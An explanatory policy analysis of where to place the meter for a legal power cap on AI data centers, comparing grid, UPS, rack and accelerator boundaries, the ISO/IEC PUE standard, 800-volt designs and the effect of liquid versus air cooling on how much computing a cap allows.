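# Where to Meter an AI Power Cap: Whole-Facility Electricity or IT Load

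## What a power cap limits and why the metering point matters

A power cap is a legal limit on the electricity an AI data center may draw. Some governments might want one to protect the grid, but in debates about AI risk the aim is to limit computing. Capping power can do this because large-scale AI computing needs a great deal of electricity, and the largest sites now draw power on the scale of a nuclear reactor's output. An inspector can also read an electricity meter without learning what the computers are working on, which makes a cap attractive when the site belongs to a rival state.

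A data center uses electricity for more than computing, so whoever drafts a power cap must choose a metering boundary, the line around the equipment whose electricity counts. A meter at the grid connection measures facility power, which is everything the site draws, including cooling, electrical losses, lighting and offices. A meter at the computing equipment measures only the IT load, the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use. The difference between the two readings is the overhead. If the law is vague about the boundary, two operators can both claim to obey the same cap while one runs much more computing than the other.

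### Where the electricity goes

Electricity usually reaches the site at high voltage. Transformers step it down, and most of it then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and converters that keep the equipment running during a power failure. Each stage loses a little electricity as heat. The rest goes to the racks, where accelerators do most of the computing. Accelerators are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends, and they mainly multiply large tables of numbers. Both training a model on huge amounts of data and running the finished model rely on this arithmetic. Ordinary processors, memory and network switches supply the accelerators with data.

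Practically all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat. A site with 800 MW of IT load therefore produces about 800 MW of heat, which the operator has to move outdoors continuously, or the chips slow down and then shut off. Fans and pumps do part of this work, and where the outside air is too warm, chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water for the building) do much of the rest. When chillers run, they are usually the largest part of the overhead. The overhead therefore depends on the cooling equipment and the weather, neither of which has anything to do with how much AI the site can train.

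### Power, energy and PUE

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts; a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured here in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 1,000 MW uses 1,000 MWh in an hour and 8.76 million MWh in a year. A cap can limit either power or energy. Under a power cap of 1,000 MW, the site can never draw more than 1,000 MW. Under an energy cap of 8.76 million MWh a year, an operator could build a 1,200 MW site, run it at full power for ten months and switch it off for two.

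The industry's usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility energy divided by IT energy. The international standard measures it over twelve months. At a PUE of 1.15, a site uses 15 MWh on overhead for every 100 MWh that reach the IT equipment. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. The name is a little misleading, because PUE doesn't measure how well the IT equipment uses its share of the energy. A hall of ten-year-old servers can have the same PUE as a hall of new ones that do many times as much computing.

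### From the cap to the computing

Dividing a site's facility power by its PUE gives its IT load. To get from there to computing takes two more factors: how much computing the equipment can do per watt at full speed, and its utilization, the share of that full speed which it reaches in practice. Put together:

computing = (facility cap ÷ PUE) × computing per watt of IT load × utilization

The metering point affects only how much power the IT equipment may use. If the cap applies to the IT load, that limit equals the cap, regardless of the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE).

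Standard PUE is a ratio of annual energy totals, so the formula fits an annual energy cap exactly. A cap in megawatts binds at particular moments, so the formula needs the ratio at those moments, which for many sites are the hottest hours of summer. The example below ignores this variation and treats each site's ratio as constant.

Under a facility cap of 1,000 MW, a site with a PUE of 1.15 can run 1,000 ÷ 1.15 = 870 MW of IT load, while a site with a PUE of 1.35 can run 1,000 ÷ 1.35 = 741 MW. The first site can therefore run 129 MW more, or 17%. The percentage is the same under any cap because it depends only on the ratio of the two PUEs (1.35 ÷ 1.15 = 1.17).

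The gap can be expressed in computing terms by assuming that both sites are filled with Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022 that writers on AI treaties use as a yardstick. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip including its share of the server. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The estimate also assumes 40% utilization, which is ordinary for a large training run, and for simplicity sets aside no power for network and storage.

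| | PUE 1.15 | PUE 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| IT load under a 1,000 MW facility cap | 870 MW | 741 MW |
| Overhead | 130 MW | 259 MW |
| H100s at full power | 682,000 | 581,000 |
| Time for a training run of 10²⁷ operations | 42 days | 50 days |
| Facility power if the cap were 1,000 MW of IT load | 1,150 MW | 1,350 MW |

Both operators obey the law, but one runs about 100,000 more accelerators. Small errors in PUE also matter, because at a PUE near 1.15, a difference of 0.01 changes the IT load by about 7.5 MW, enough to power about 5,900 H100s.

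The second operator can also catch up. If better cooling brings the PUE down from 1.35 to 1.15, the site gains 129 MW of IT load without drawing more power from the grid. That suits a government that wants to protect its grid, but if the aim was to hold computing steady, it is the growth that the drafters meant to prevent. Under an IT-load cap, by contrast, the two sites get equal IT loads, and the less efficient one draws 200 MW more from the grid, as the last row of the table shows.

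The right metering boundary can remove cooling and electrical losses from the comparison, but equal caps still won't mean equal computing, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. This second factor in the formula varies more than the first. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 400 watts, while the next generation, the H100, performs about 989 trillion on 700 watts. That is roughly 80% more computing per watt, several times the effect of the PUE gap in the example.

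### Power caps as a policy idea

The best-developed treaty proposals count computing operations instead of limiting power. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model can be. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of computation, so FLOP relate to FLOP/s as megawatt-hours relate to megawatts.

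*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal with verification and leave the limit open. The other four, all from 2025, give numbers. They are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The first calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to enforce the limits.

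| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for post-training | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

(Post-training is the further training that adapts a model after its main training run.)

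None of these limits is in watts, so none comes with a metering boundary that a drafter could copy. Five of the eight proposals do list monitoring power consumption as a way to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten left out works that introduce only a single policy, so their comparison could have missed a proposal for a power cap alone. Power thresholds also appear in ordinary law, for instance where a government requires data centers above a certain size to report their energy use.

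Converting the treaty limits into power shows how far a power cap could serve the same purpose. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 128 MW of IT load. At the grid connection, that is 147 MW with a PUE of 1.15 and 172 MW with a PUE of 1.35, so a drafter who writes the limit in facility power has to choose a figure. Much of the existing literature can ignore this difference. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, put both the heat load and the electricity draw of a 10,000-H100 site at about 10 MW, as though it had no overhead. That approximation is harmless when asking whether a satellite or a utility company would notice the site, but under a cap, the overhead is what the parties would dispute.

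Limits on total FLOP translate less well into a power cap, because a cap restricts how fast a site computes but not how long it runs. The 1,000 MW sites in the example would take little more than an hour to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. To keep a site below that threshold even in a full year of training, the cap would have to be about 100 kW of IT load, or some 80 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data center of around that size fits inside a 12-meter container and uses about as much electricity as any one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. For the 10²⁷ FLOP limits, the same calculation gives about 100 MW, a large industrial load that is much harder to overlook. A power cap is therefore a plausible way to limit very large training runs, but it would work poorly for runs at the strictest thresholds.

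Any such number would also become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten point to algorithmic progress, which lowers the computing that a dangerous capability requires, and to hardware progress, which fits the same computing into smaller facilities. Only the first directly weakens a FLOP limit, but both weaken a limit in megawatts, since each new generation of chips gets more operations out of the same power. Under a fixed cap, an operator who replaced A100s with H100s would gain far more computing than one who rebuilt the cooling. Revising the number regularly therefore matters at least as much as the choice of metering boundary, though the drafters must settle the boundary at the start.

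The governments that would have to agree on a cap are still in the early stages of talks on AI. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The plans include exchanges on model testing but, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), no commitment to slow AI development. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

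## The possible metering points, from the grid connection to the chip

Electricity passes through a chain of equipment between the power line outside a data center and the chips inside, and an inspector could fit a meter at almost any point along it. Readings are lower closer to the chips because some of the power is lost in the equipment or used for cooling. A cap on "the power of the data center" or "the IT load" has to specify where the power is measured, or the operator will choose.

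### The electrical path

Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes how electricity usually gets from the grid to the chips. The utility delivers alternating current (AC) at, for example, 35,000 volts, and transformers step it down to 415 volts. The current then passes through the UPS to distribution units, which split it among the rows of racks. Inside each rack, power supplies convert it to direct current (DC) at 54 volts, and converters on the server trays lower the voltage further for the chips. Nvidia says the whole chain may be less than 90% efficient, so more than a tenth of the electricity can be lost as heat before it reaches the chips.

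The site from the earlier example, with 1,000 MW of facility power and a PUE of 1.15, can illustrate the readings. Suppose that gas turbines on the site supply 100 MW of its power and that it holds 6,700 GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack has 72 accelerators of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the rated power of each accelerator as 1,200 watts. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, estimate that each rack draws 123.6 kW, which leaves 42 MW of the IT load for storage, ordinary servers and the network between racks. The losses at each stage are assumed values, chosen to add up to the site's 130 MW of overhead.

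| Position of the meter | Reading | Facility power ÷ reading | What the meter leaves out, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection plus on-site generators | 1,000 MW | 1.00 | nothing (this is facility power) |
| Transformer output | 990 MW | 1.01 | 10 MW of transformer losses |
| UPS input | 917 MW | 1.09 | 73 MW for the cooling plant, lighting and offices |
| UPS output | 890 MW | 1.12 | 27 MW of UPS losses |
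| Distribution output | 880 MW | 1.14 | 10 MW of distribution losses and of cooling equipment on backup power |
| Equipment input | 870 MW | 1.15 | 10 MW of cable losses and of coolant pumps outside the racks |
| Output of the power supplies in the racks | 848 MW | 1.18 | 22 MW of losses in converting AC to DC |
| Accelerators | 579 MW | 1.73 | 269 MW for processors, network, storage, fans and further conversion |

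A meter at the grid connection would read only 900 MW because it doesn't measure the turbines' output. It is the easiest meter to inspect, since the utility usually has one there for billing. But under a grid-only cap, an operator could add turbines and racks indefinitely without changing the reading. A whole-facility cap therefore has to include on-site generation if it is meant to limit computing, but not if it is meant only to protect the grid.

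Transformer losses matter less, though at a 1 GW facility a 1% loss is 10 MW. The drafters should state whether the meter is on the high-voltage or low-voltage side, because practice differs with who owns the transformer.

The largest drop in metered power before the racks comes where the cooling plant branches off. A meter at the UPS input leaves out most of the cooling but still counts UPS losses and the power that recharges the batteries. Readings from the UPS output inward are similar, and people in the industry call all of them "IT load". But the 20 MW difference between the UPS output and the equipment input would run about 160 racks, or some 11,600 accelerators.

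### What the international standard counts

Drafters can use the definitions for these points in ISO/IEC 30134-2, the PUE standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), replaced the 2016 text in January 2026. The standard uses the name PUE only for a ratio measured over a continuous 12 months and calls the ratio over any other period interim PUE.

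In the standard, IT energy covers servers, storage, network equipment, other equipment inside the racks, and the screens and workstations that staff use in the computer room to manage them. Total energy adds all the overhead, including elevators, security systems and fire protection. A company that rents out space in its data center must also include the offices, control rooms and loading areas that the operation needs. If it exports its waste heat, for instance to warm nearby buildings, it must also count the electricity used to do so.

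The line between IT and overhead sometimes depends on what a machine is for. A server that only runs the building's cooling or security counts as overhead, while an identical server that runs customers' programs counts as IT. Building-control servers use little power when operators label them honestly. Under an IT-load cap, however, an operator would gain by labeling other servers as building controls, and no meter can detect what a server is for. A treaty could prevent this by counting every server as IT.

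For on-site generation, the operator adds the measured electrical output of each generator, whether it is a gas turbine, a fuel cell or a solar array. The calculation doesn't include the generator's fuel or efficiency. The operator subtracts exported electricity only if it is metered. If any required form of energy is unmeasured, the site can't call its figure a PUE and must report it under another name. This last rule is worth copying, because under a cap an operator with an unmetered generator would be unable to show compliance.

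A site can also buy its cooling. District cooling companies pipe chilled water to several customers, so the electricity for the chillers appears on the supplier's bill and no electricity meter at the data center registers it. ISO/IEC has the operator measure the heat that the water carries away and convert it into electricity:

electricity added to the total = heat removed × conversion factor

The factor is the electricity the supplier uses, including for pumps, per kilowatt-hour of cooling it delivers. In the standard's example, a supplier uses 20 million kWh a year to deliver 100 million kWh of cooling, which gives a factor of 0.2. If the factor is unknown, the operator must use 0.4. In another example, 50,000 cubic meters of water arrive at 15 °C and leave at 25 °C, carrying away 581,500 kWh of heat. That adds 116,300 kWh to the total at a factor of 0.2, or 232,600 kWh at 0.4.

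If the 1,000 MW site bought chilled water to remove a tenth of its IT heat, or 87 MW, the purchase would count as 17 MW at the factor of 0.2 and as 35 MW at the default of 0.4. Operators with efficient suppliers therefore have a reason to produce the supplier's data, but those whose suppliers need more than 0.4 have a reason to leave the factor unknown, so a treaty's default should be higher than the worst plausible value. The standard's factor is also an average over the reporting period, normally a year. A cap in megawatts would need a factor for the hottest hours, when chillers use more electricity to remove the same heat.

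### Three readings of the same IT load

The standard lets operators choose where to measure IT energy and defines three categories based on the measurement point. Category 1 uses readings from the output of the UPS or a direct-current supply, Category 2 from the output of the distribution units, and Category 3 from the input of the IT equipment. For Category 3, operators can use metered power strips in the racks, meters at the sockets, or the devices' own sensors.

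In category 1, IT energy includes losses between the UPS and the racks, as well as the energy used by any cooling equipment on the same circuits. The site in the table would have a PUE of 1.12 in category 1, 1.14 in category 2 and 1.15 in category 3. An inspector who divided 1,000 MW by the category 1 figure would get 890 MW and overestimate the power at the equipment by 20 MW. ISO/IEC requires operators to state the category next to the value, and recommends category 2 or 3 for any PUE of 1.15 or lower. Many efficient AI sites fall in that range, so a treaty that relies on PUE should require category 3 for them.

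The standard also states that PUE "shall not be used to compare different data centres", because weather, the choice and use of IT equipment, and the amount of spare equipment all affect the ratio. If a treaty relied on PUE, an operator's lawyers would cite this rule, even though ISO/IEC advertises the standard as making facilities "easier to compare", including across organizations.

A cap can still use PUE under this rule. Dividing a site's total energy by its own PUE gives its IT energy, however the weather affected the ratio. A problem arises if a treaty uses the PUE of some sites to set the allowances of others, for instance through a reference PUE fixed in advance for a type of site or climate. An operator who received a smaller allowance could then object that the standard forbids this comparison. It seems safer for the treaty to borrow the standard's definitions of total and IT energy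 and set its own rules for comparison.

A company's ratio of facility energy to IT energy can change with the measurement boundary. An older Google page, *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, gives a fleet average of 1.10 and states that Google could report as little as 1.06 with narrower boundaries. Under a facility cap of 1,000 MW, using 1.06 instead of 1.10 would raise the calculated IT load by 34 MW with no new machines. The difference of 0.04 is also four times the improvement from 1.10 to 1.09, the fleet average for 2024 in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*.

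### Fans and pumps inside the racks

The standard is ambiguous about cooling equipment inside the racks. Its list of IT energy includes "equipment inside cabinets, frames and racks", with fans and pumps among the examples. For category 3, though, non-IT loads "shall be excluded", and a note limits the measurement to IT energy. The two passages are compatible if rack fans count as IT equipment. That is probably the better interpretation, since a meter on a server's power cord can't separate the fans' energy from the chips'. But an operator with a large fan load could argue that a fan is cooling equipment wherever it is, and subtract its energy.

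Liquid cooling raises a similar problem, because the classification of its pumps depends only on where they are installed. A coolant distribution unit contains the pumps and heat exchanger that circulate liquid through the servers. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists two options: a unit inside the rack, or a larger 1.3 MW unit that stands in the row and can serve about ten racks. Under the standard's list, the pumps count as IT load in the rack and as overhead in the row, although they do the same job in both places.

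A treaty can specify whether it limits the IT load, including all fans and pumps inside the racks, or electronics power, which is the IT load minus those fans and pumps. Electronics power follows computing more closely, but measuring it takes sensors inside the servers or an agreed deduction for each server model. The choice matters more for air-cooled servers, which need far more fan power than liquid-cooled ones.

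### AI halls without a UPS

A law that copied category 1 would fail at some of the newest AI sites, because their accelerators have no UPS. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes one such site, Fairwater near Atlanta, which holds GB200 and GB300 racks of about 140 kW each. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid, so it gives the accelerators no UPS, on-site generators or duplicate power feeds, which saves money and construction time. An outage does less harm to training than to many other uses of a data center, since a run can resume from its last saved copy.

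The standard refers to the output of the UPS "or equivalent", but it is unclear what would count as equivalent in such a hall. Storage and ordinary servers may still have a UPS. If the 1,000 MW site followed this design and used a UPS to protect only the 42 MW of equipment outside its accelerator racks, a meter at the UPS output would measure 42 MW of an 870 MW IT load, and the cap would not limit the accelerators. Metering at the distribution output or the equipment input avoids the problem because both points exist with or without a UPS.

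Leaving out the UPS would also save about 25 MW of losses, which a site under a facility cap could use to run roughly 180 more racks along with their cooling. Under a cap at the equipment input, the saving would lower the electricity bill but add no computing.

On-site batteries can also smooth the power draw of AI training. Thousands of accelerators in a training run compute and exchange data in step, and Nvidia reports that a rack's power can swing between about 30% and 100% within milliseconds. To protect the grid from these swings, Microsoft uses on-site energy storage, power limits that the accelerators enforce on themselves, and software that adds extra work when activity drops. A meter on the grid side of the storage records a smooth draw, while one on the rack side records the peaks. A cap in megawatts therefore has to specify which side of the storage the meter is on and how many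 minutes it averages over. The extra work counts as IT load wherever the meter is, even if it contributes nothing to training.

The meter must also cover more than the building that houses the accelerators. Microsoft's other Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, has its accelerators in a two-story hall and its storage and ordinary servers in a separate building, according to notes by Glenn Lockwood. That second building contains millions of processor cores that prepare and process data for AI training. The cooling plant is in a third building. A meter on the accelerator hall alone would miss the other two buildings, so the treaty should define a data center as the whole campus, including any building that serves the same computing system.

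### 800-volt direct current

In today's racks, the power supplies that convert AC to DC sit beside the servers, and their losses count as IT load. Nvidia is working with other companies to move that conversion out of the rack, because racks are heading toward a megawatt each and delivering that much power at 54 volts would take an impractical amount of copper. At 800 volts, the same power needs about a fifteenth of the current. *800 VDC Architecture*, a white paper by Huntington and Tu that Nvidia published in 2026, describes three designs that would exist alongside the present one.

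| Design | Where AC becomes DC | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Present standard | in each computing rack | in use |
| Power rack | in a separate rack of about 660 kW next to the computing racks | production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power center | at the end of a row, in units of up to 2 MW | third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| Power block | in units of about 4.8 MW, designed for containers outside the building | in development; a more compact type toward 2029 |

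Nvidia also describes a version that converts 13,800-volt grid power directly to 800 volts at the edge of the data center.

As power conversion moves outward, its losses shift from IT load to overhead. Suppose the 1,000 MW site switched to power blocks and the new converters lost as much power as the old ones. The reading at the equipment input would drop from 870 to 848 MW and the PUE would rise from 1.15 to 1.18, although the chips and the electricity bill stayed the same. Under an IT-load cap of 870 MW, the operator could use the 22 MW difference for about 180 more racks, or 13,000 accelerators. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the first 800-volt racks still have to convert 800 volts to 54 inside. Under a facility cap, the switch would make room for more racks only if it reduced total losses.

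The power rack is the hardest case to classify. The standard counts distribution equipment inside racks as IT, but its definition of that equipment refers to sockets in the same rack, and a power rack supplies neighboring racks. It can also hold batteries that supply 80 kW for a minute, which makes it resemble a small UPS. An operator could plausibly put the meter on either side of it.

The treaty could treat old and new designs alike by metering power at the AC input of the last converter that turns AC into DC. That point is the equipment input in a conventional rack and the input of the power rack or power center in the newer designs, so the conversion losses always count. Power blocks would need a correction because they also contain a transformer. Alternatively, the treaty could place the meter on the DC side everywhere. Huntington and Tu already include meters in the distribution equipment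 of the power-center design, but conventional racks would need a trustworthy reading from inside the rack.

### Metering only the accelerators

The narrowest boundary would count only the accelerators, since they do most of the arithmetic that the cap is meant to limit. Changes to the UPS, the cooling or the power supplies would no longer affect the reading, but a large part of the computing system would go unmetered.

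Patel and colleagues estimate that a GB200 rack draws 123.6 kW. It has 18 computing trays of up to 6.3 kW, each with four accelerators and two ordinary processors, and nine trays of switches that connect the accelerators. The 72 accelerators take 86.4 kW, at 1,200 watts each, and the 36 processors take around 11 kW. Fans, network cards and other parts of the computing trays take another 16 kW, and the switches and power-supply losses take 10 kW. A meter that covered only the accelerators would therefore miss 30% of the rack's power, as well as all power used outside the rack.

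Other sources give higher power figures for the same rack. Supermicro gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kW, and Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 145 kW. For the newer GB300 rack, Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled and 18 kW of air-cooled equipment, while TechRadar's *Got a spare USD50,000* puts each accelerator at 1,400 watts. These figures and those for the H100 server in the earlier example give the following shares.

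| System | Accelerators at rated power | Whole server or rack | Accelerator share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 accelerators) | 5.6 kW | 10.2 kW | 55% |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72) | 86.4 kW | 123.6–145 kW | 60–70% |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72) | 100.8 kW | 136 kW | 74% |

The figures mix manufacturers' ratings with outside estimates, so differences of a few points mean little. But the rise in the accelerators' share of IT power from 55% to 74% is too large to dismiss, and it shows a weakness of the IT-load cap. Under a 100 MW cap, an operator who replaced H100 servers with GB300 racks would raise accelerator power from 55 to 74 MW, about a third, before counting any improvement in the chips themselves. An accelerator-only cap would prevent this, but it would not limit the gains from chips that compute more per watt.

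Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators across 16 racks, four of which contain only switches (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, 2025). The system also has 192 ordinary processors, according to China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*. Shilov puts its total power, including networking and storage, at around 559 kW, or 1.46 kW per accelerator. The accelerators would account for 55% of that total if each drew 800 watts, and 69% if each drew 1,000 watts.

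The connections between the accelerators explain part of the rest. Nvidia links the accelerators within a rack by copper cable. Patel and colleagues calculate that optical links would have needed 648 transceivers per rack, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, which at about 30 watts each would have added nearly 20 kW. Huawei's system spans too many racks for copper and uses 6,912 slower transceivers. If each draws 5 to 10 watts, they use 35 to 69 kW, or 6 to 12% of the system's power. This power would count toward an IT-load cap but not an accelerator-only cap, so the choice would probably matter to both governments.

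*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) compares two ways to measure the energy that Google's Gemini assistant uses to answer a prompt. The narrow method counts only active accelerators, while the full method adds processors and memory, idle machines and overhead. An operator keeps some idle machines ready for sudden demand, and they still draw power. If the treaty counted only active accelerators, it would leave out this capacity, which the operator could switch to training at any time.

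An accelerator-only cap is also hard to meter. In a GB200 rack, two accelerators and one processor share a circuit board that draws 2.7 kW. Patel and colleagues describe four 12-volt connectors that feed the whole board, and indicate that the processor and accelerators can share a power budget as the workload requires. An ordinary meter on the cables to those connectors would measure the combined power of all three chips. To measure them separately, an inspector would have to trust sensors that the manufacturer built into the board and software that the operator controls.

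## How liquid and air cooling change the ratio

Server fans count as IT load, so an air-cooled site and a liquid-cooled site with the same IT load can have quite different amounts of power left for their chips. PUE doesn't show this difference, and an IT-load cap doesn't correct for it.

### How heat leaves an air-cooled server

In an air-cooled server, heat passes from each chip into a heat sink, a block of metal fins. Fans inside the server blow room air through the fins, and the air comes out of the back of the rack much warmer. Air handlers, which are large fans with water-filled coils, draw in this hot air, cool it and return it to the room. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. Its compressor moves heat from the water into a second loop at a higher temperature, and a cooling tower or a bank of fans releases that heat outdoors.

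Of these machines, only the server fans draw power through the IT meter, and the rest are overhead. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* puts cooling at 60–80% of overhead electricity and the electrical system at 15–30%.

Air carries heat poorly. Fans have to move almost 7 cubic meters of air per second to remove 120 kW, roughly the heat output of a GB200 rack, if the air warms by 15 °C. Water that warms by the same amount has to flow at only about 2 liters per second. Nvidia says the air for such a rack would have to be below freezing or move at nearly gale speed. Conventional air cooling reaches its limit at 15–20 kW per rack, according to *曙光液冷“全家桶”亮相WAIC* (陶, 2026), a report from a Shanghai AI trade fair.

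### Cold plates and immersion

The most common form of liquid cooling replaces the heat sink with a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip. Coolant, usually water with an additive, flows through the channels and absorbs the chip's heat. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant and transfers its heat to a separate loop of building water. Other pumps send that water to a chiller or directly to outdoor coolers.

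Cold plates rarely cover every component. Memory, network cards and power supplies often still release their heat into the air, so the racks keep a few fans and the room keeps some air handlers. According to Vertiv's *Quantifying the impact on PUE and energy consumption when introducing liquid cooling*, cold plates can handle about 75% of the heat. The GB300 rack already exceeds that, at about 87%. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia has described a system in which liquid cools every chip and network component, according to 金融界's *我国首部数据中心液冷国标发布，2026年成为液冷放量元年* (2026).

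Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, and the servers need no fans. In the simpler version, the fluid stays liquid and pumps circulate it. In the phase-change version, it boils on the hot chips, and the vapor condenses on a cold surface and drips back. UNEP-CCC's *Innovative data centre cooling technologies in China* (2021) also lists spray cooling.

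| Machine | Air-cooled site | Site with cold plates | Side of the IT meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server fans | remove all the heat | remove the remainder | IT load |
| Coolant pumps | none | remove most of the heat | IT load inside the rack, overhead outside it |
| Air handlers | cool all the air | cool the remainder | overhead |
| Building water pumps | yes | yes | overhead |
| Chiller | runs in warm weather | may run much less, if the water is warm | overhead |
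| Outdoor coolers or towers | yes | yes | overhead |

### Why warmer water can replace the chiller

Heat flows on its own only from a warmer place to a cooler one. If a site needs water at 7 °C and the air outside is at 30 °C, only a refrigeration machine can move the heat outdoors. If the site can use liquid at 45 °C, the outside air is 15 °C cooler, and a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans) can remove the heat.

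Such warm water can cool a chip because the cold plate touches the chip, so a modest temperature difference is enough to remove a lot of heat. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique et al., 2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one air-cooled and one with cold plates. Under load, the liquid-cooled H100s stayed at 41–50 °C with 20 °C water, or 21–30 °C above the water. With the same margin, 45 °C water would put an H100 at 66–75 °C, not much hotter than the 54–72 °C of the air-cooled H100s in the test.

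Nvidia designs its newest systems for liquid coolant at 45 °C. Its *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says that dry coolers can then reject the heat "for much of the year", with far less mechanical cooling and almost no water consumption. This is a vendor's design claim, and "much of the year" may not include the hottest hours, when a cap in megawatts is most likely to bind. A site that still cools some of its equipment with air also needs colder water for that equipment.

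### A worked example with server fans

Suppose an air-cooled and a liquid-cooled site run the same electronics and both still use chillers. The following figures are illustrative.

| | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics power | 85 MW | 85 MW |
| Fans and pumps inside the racks | 15 MW | 2 MW |
| IT load | 100 MW | 87 MW |
| Overhead | 30 MW | 26 MW |
| Facility power | 130 MW | 113 MW |
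| PUE | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Electronics power under a facility cap of 130 MW | 85 MW | 97.8 MW |
| Electronics power under an IT-load cap of 100 MW | 85 MW | 97.7 MW |

Liquid cooling saves 13 MW of fan power. Fan power also turns into heat, so the cooling plant has 13 MW less heat to remove, and the overhead falls by another 4 MW. The same electronics now need 13% less electricity, but PUE stays at 1.30 because facility power and IT load fall by the same proportion.

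The electronics power under each cap follows from the share that reaches the electronics:

facility cap: 130 × (85 ÷ 113) = 97.8 MW

IT-load cap: 100 × (85 ÷ 87) = 97.7 MW

Either way, the liquid-cooled site gets 15% more electronics power than the air-cooled one. An IT-load cap is not neutral between cooling types, because the whole advantage here comes from inside the racks. A cap of 85 MW on electronics power would allow both sites the same electronics power, and the air-cooled site would then draw 17 MW more from the grid.

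PUE can get worse when a site saves electricity. If the operator in the example had changed the servers and the overhead had stayed at 30 MW, IT load would have dropped from 100 to 87 MW and facility power from 130 to 117 MW, but PUE would have risen from 1.30 to 1.34. SemiAnalysis warns of this effect in comparisons of otherwise identical servers.

The two caps give different results once the liquid-cooled site stops using its chillers. At the efficiency in ISO/IEC's district-cooling example, 0.2 kWh of electricity per kWh of heat, removing 87 MW of heat with chillers takes about 17 of the 26 MW of overhead. If dry coolers did the same work with 3 MW, the overhead would fall to 12 MW and the PUE to 1.14. Under the facility cap of 130 MW, the site could then run 112 MW of electronics, 31% more than the air-cooled site. Under the IT-load cap, its advantage would still be 15%, because only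 savings inside the racks free up power under that cap.

An IT-load cap also gives operators a reason to move fans out of the servers. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, a 2013 conference paper by Patterson, Poole and colleagues, describes three data centers with identical workloads. One moves air with both building fans and server fans, one with server fans alone and one with building fans alone. The site with only server fans probably has the lowest PUE and the site with only building fans the highest, but this ranking doesn't show which site uses the least electricity. An IT-load cap reverses the incentive, because the site with only building fans can install the most electronics when none of its fans count toward the cap.

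Operators can shift the load more subtly by lowering the room temperature. Colder air lets the server fans slow down, which lowers the IT load, but the chillers use more electricity to supply it. Under an IT-load cap, an operator could waste electricity on chillers to make room for a few more racks. Inspectors would find this hard to challenge because cool server rooms are normal.

### Total usage effectiveness

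Patterson and colleagues wanted a ratio that stays the same when a fan moves from one side of the IT boundary to the other. They proposed two, both measured over a year like PUE:

IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE) = IT energy ÷ energy that reaches the computing components

total-power usage effectiveness (TUE) = PUE × ITUE = facility energy ÷ energy that reaches the computing components

If electronics power is used as a proxy for the power drawn by the computing components, the air-cooled site in the example has an ITUE of 1.18 and a TUE of 1.53. The liquid-cooled site has an ITUE of 1.02 and a TUE of 1.33. The TUEs differ by 15%, which matches the difference in electronics power under a facility cap. Under an IT-load cap, the difference in electronics power matches the difference in ITUE instead.

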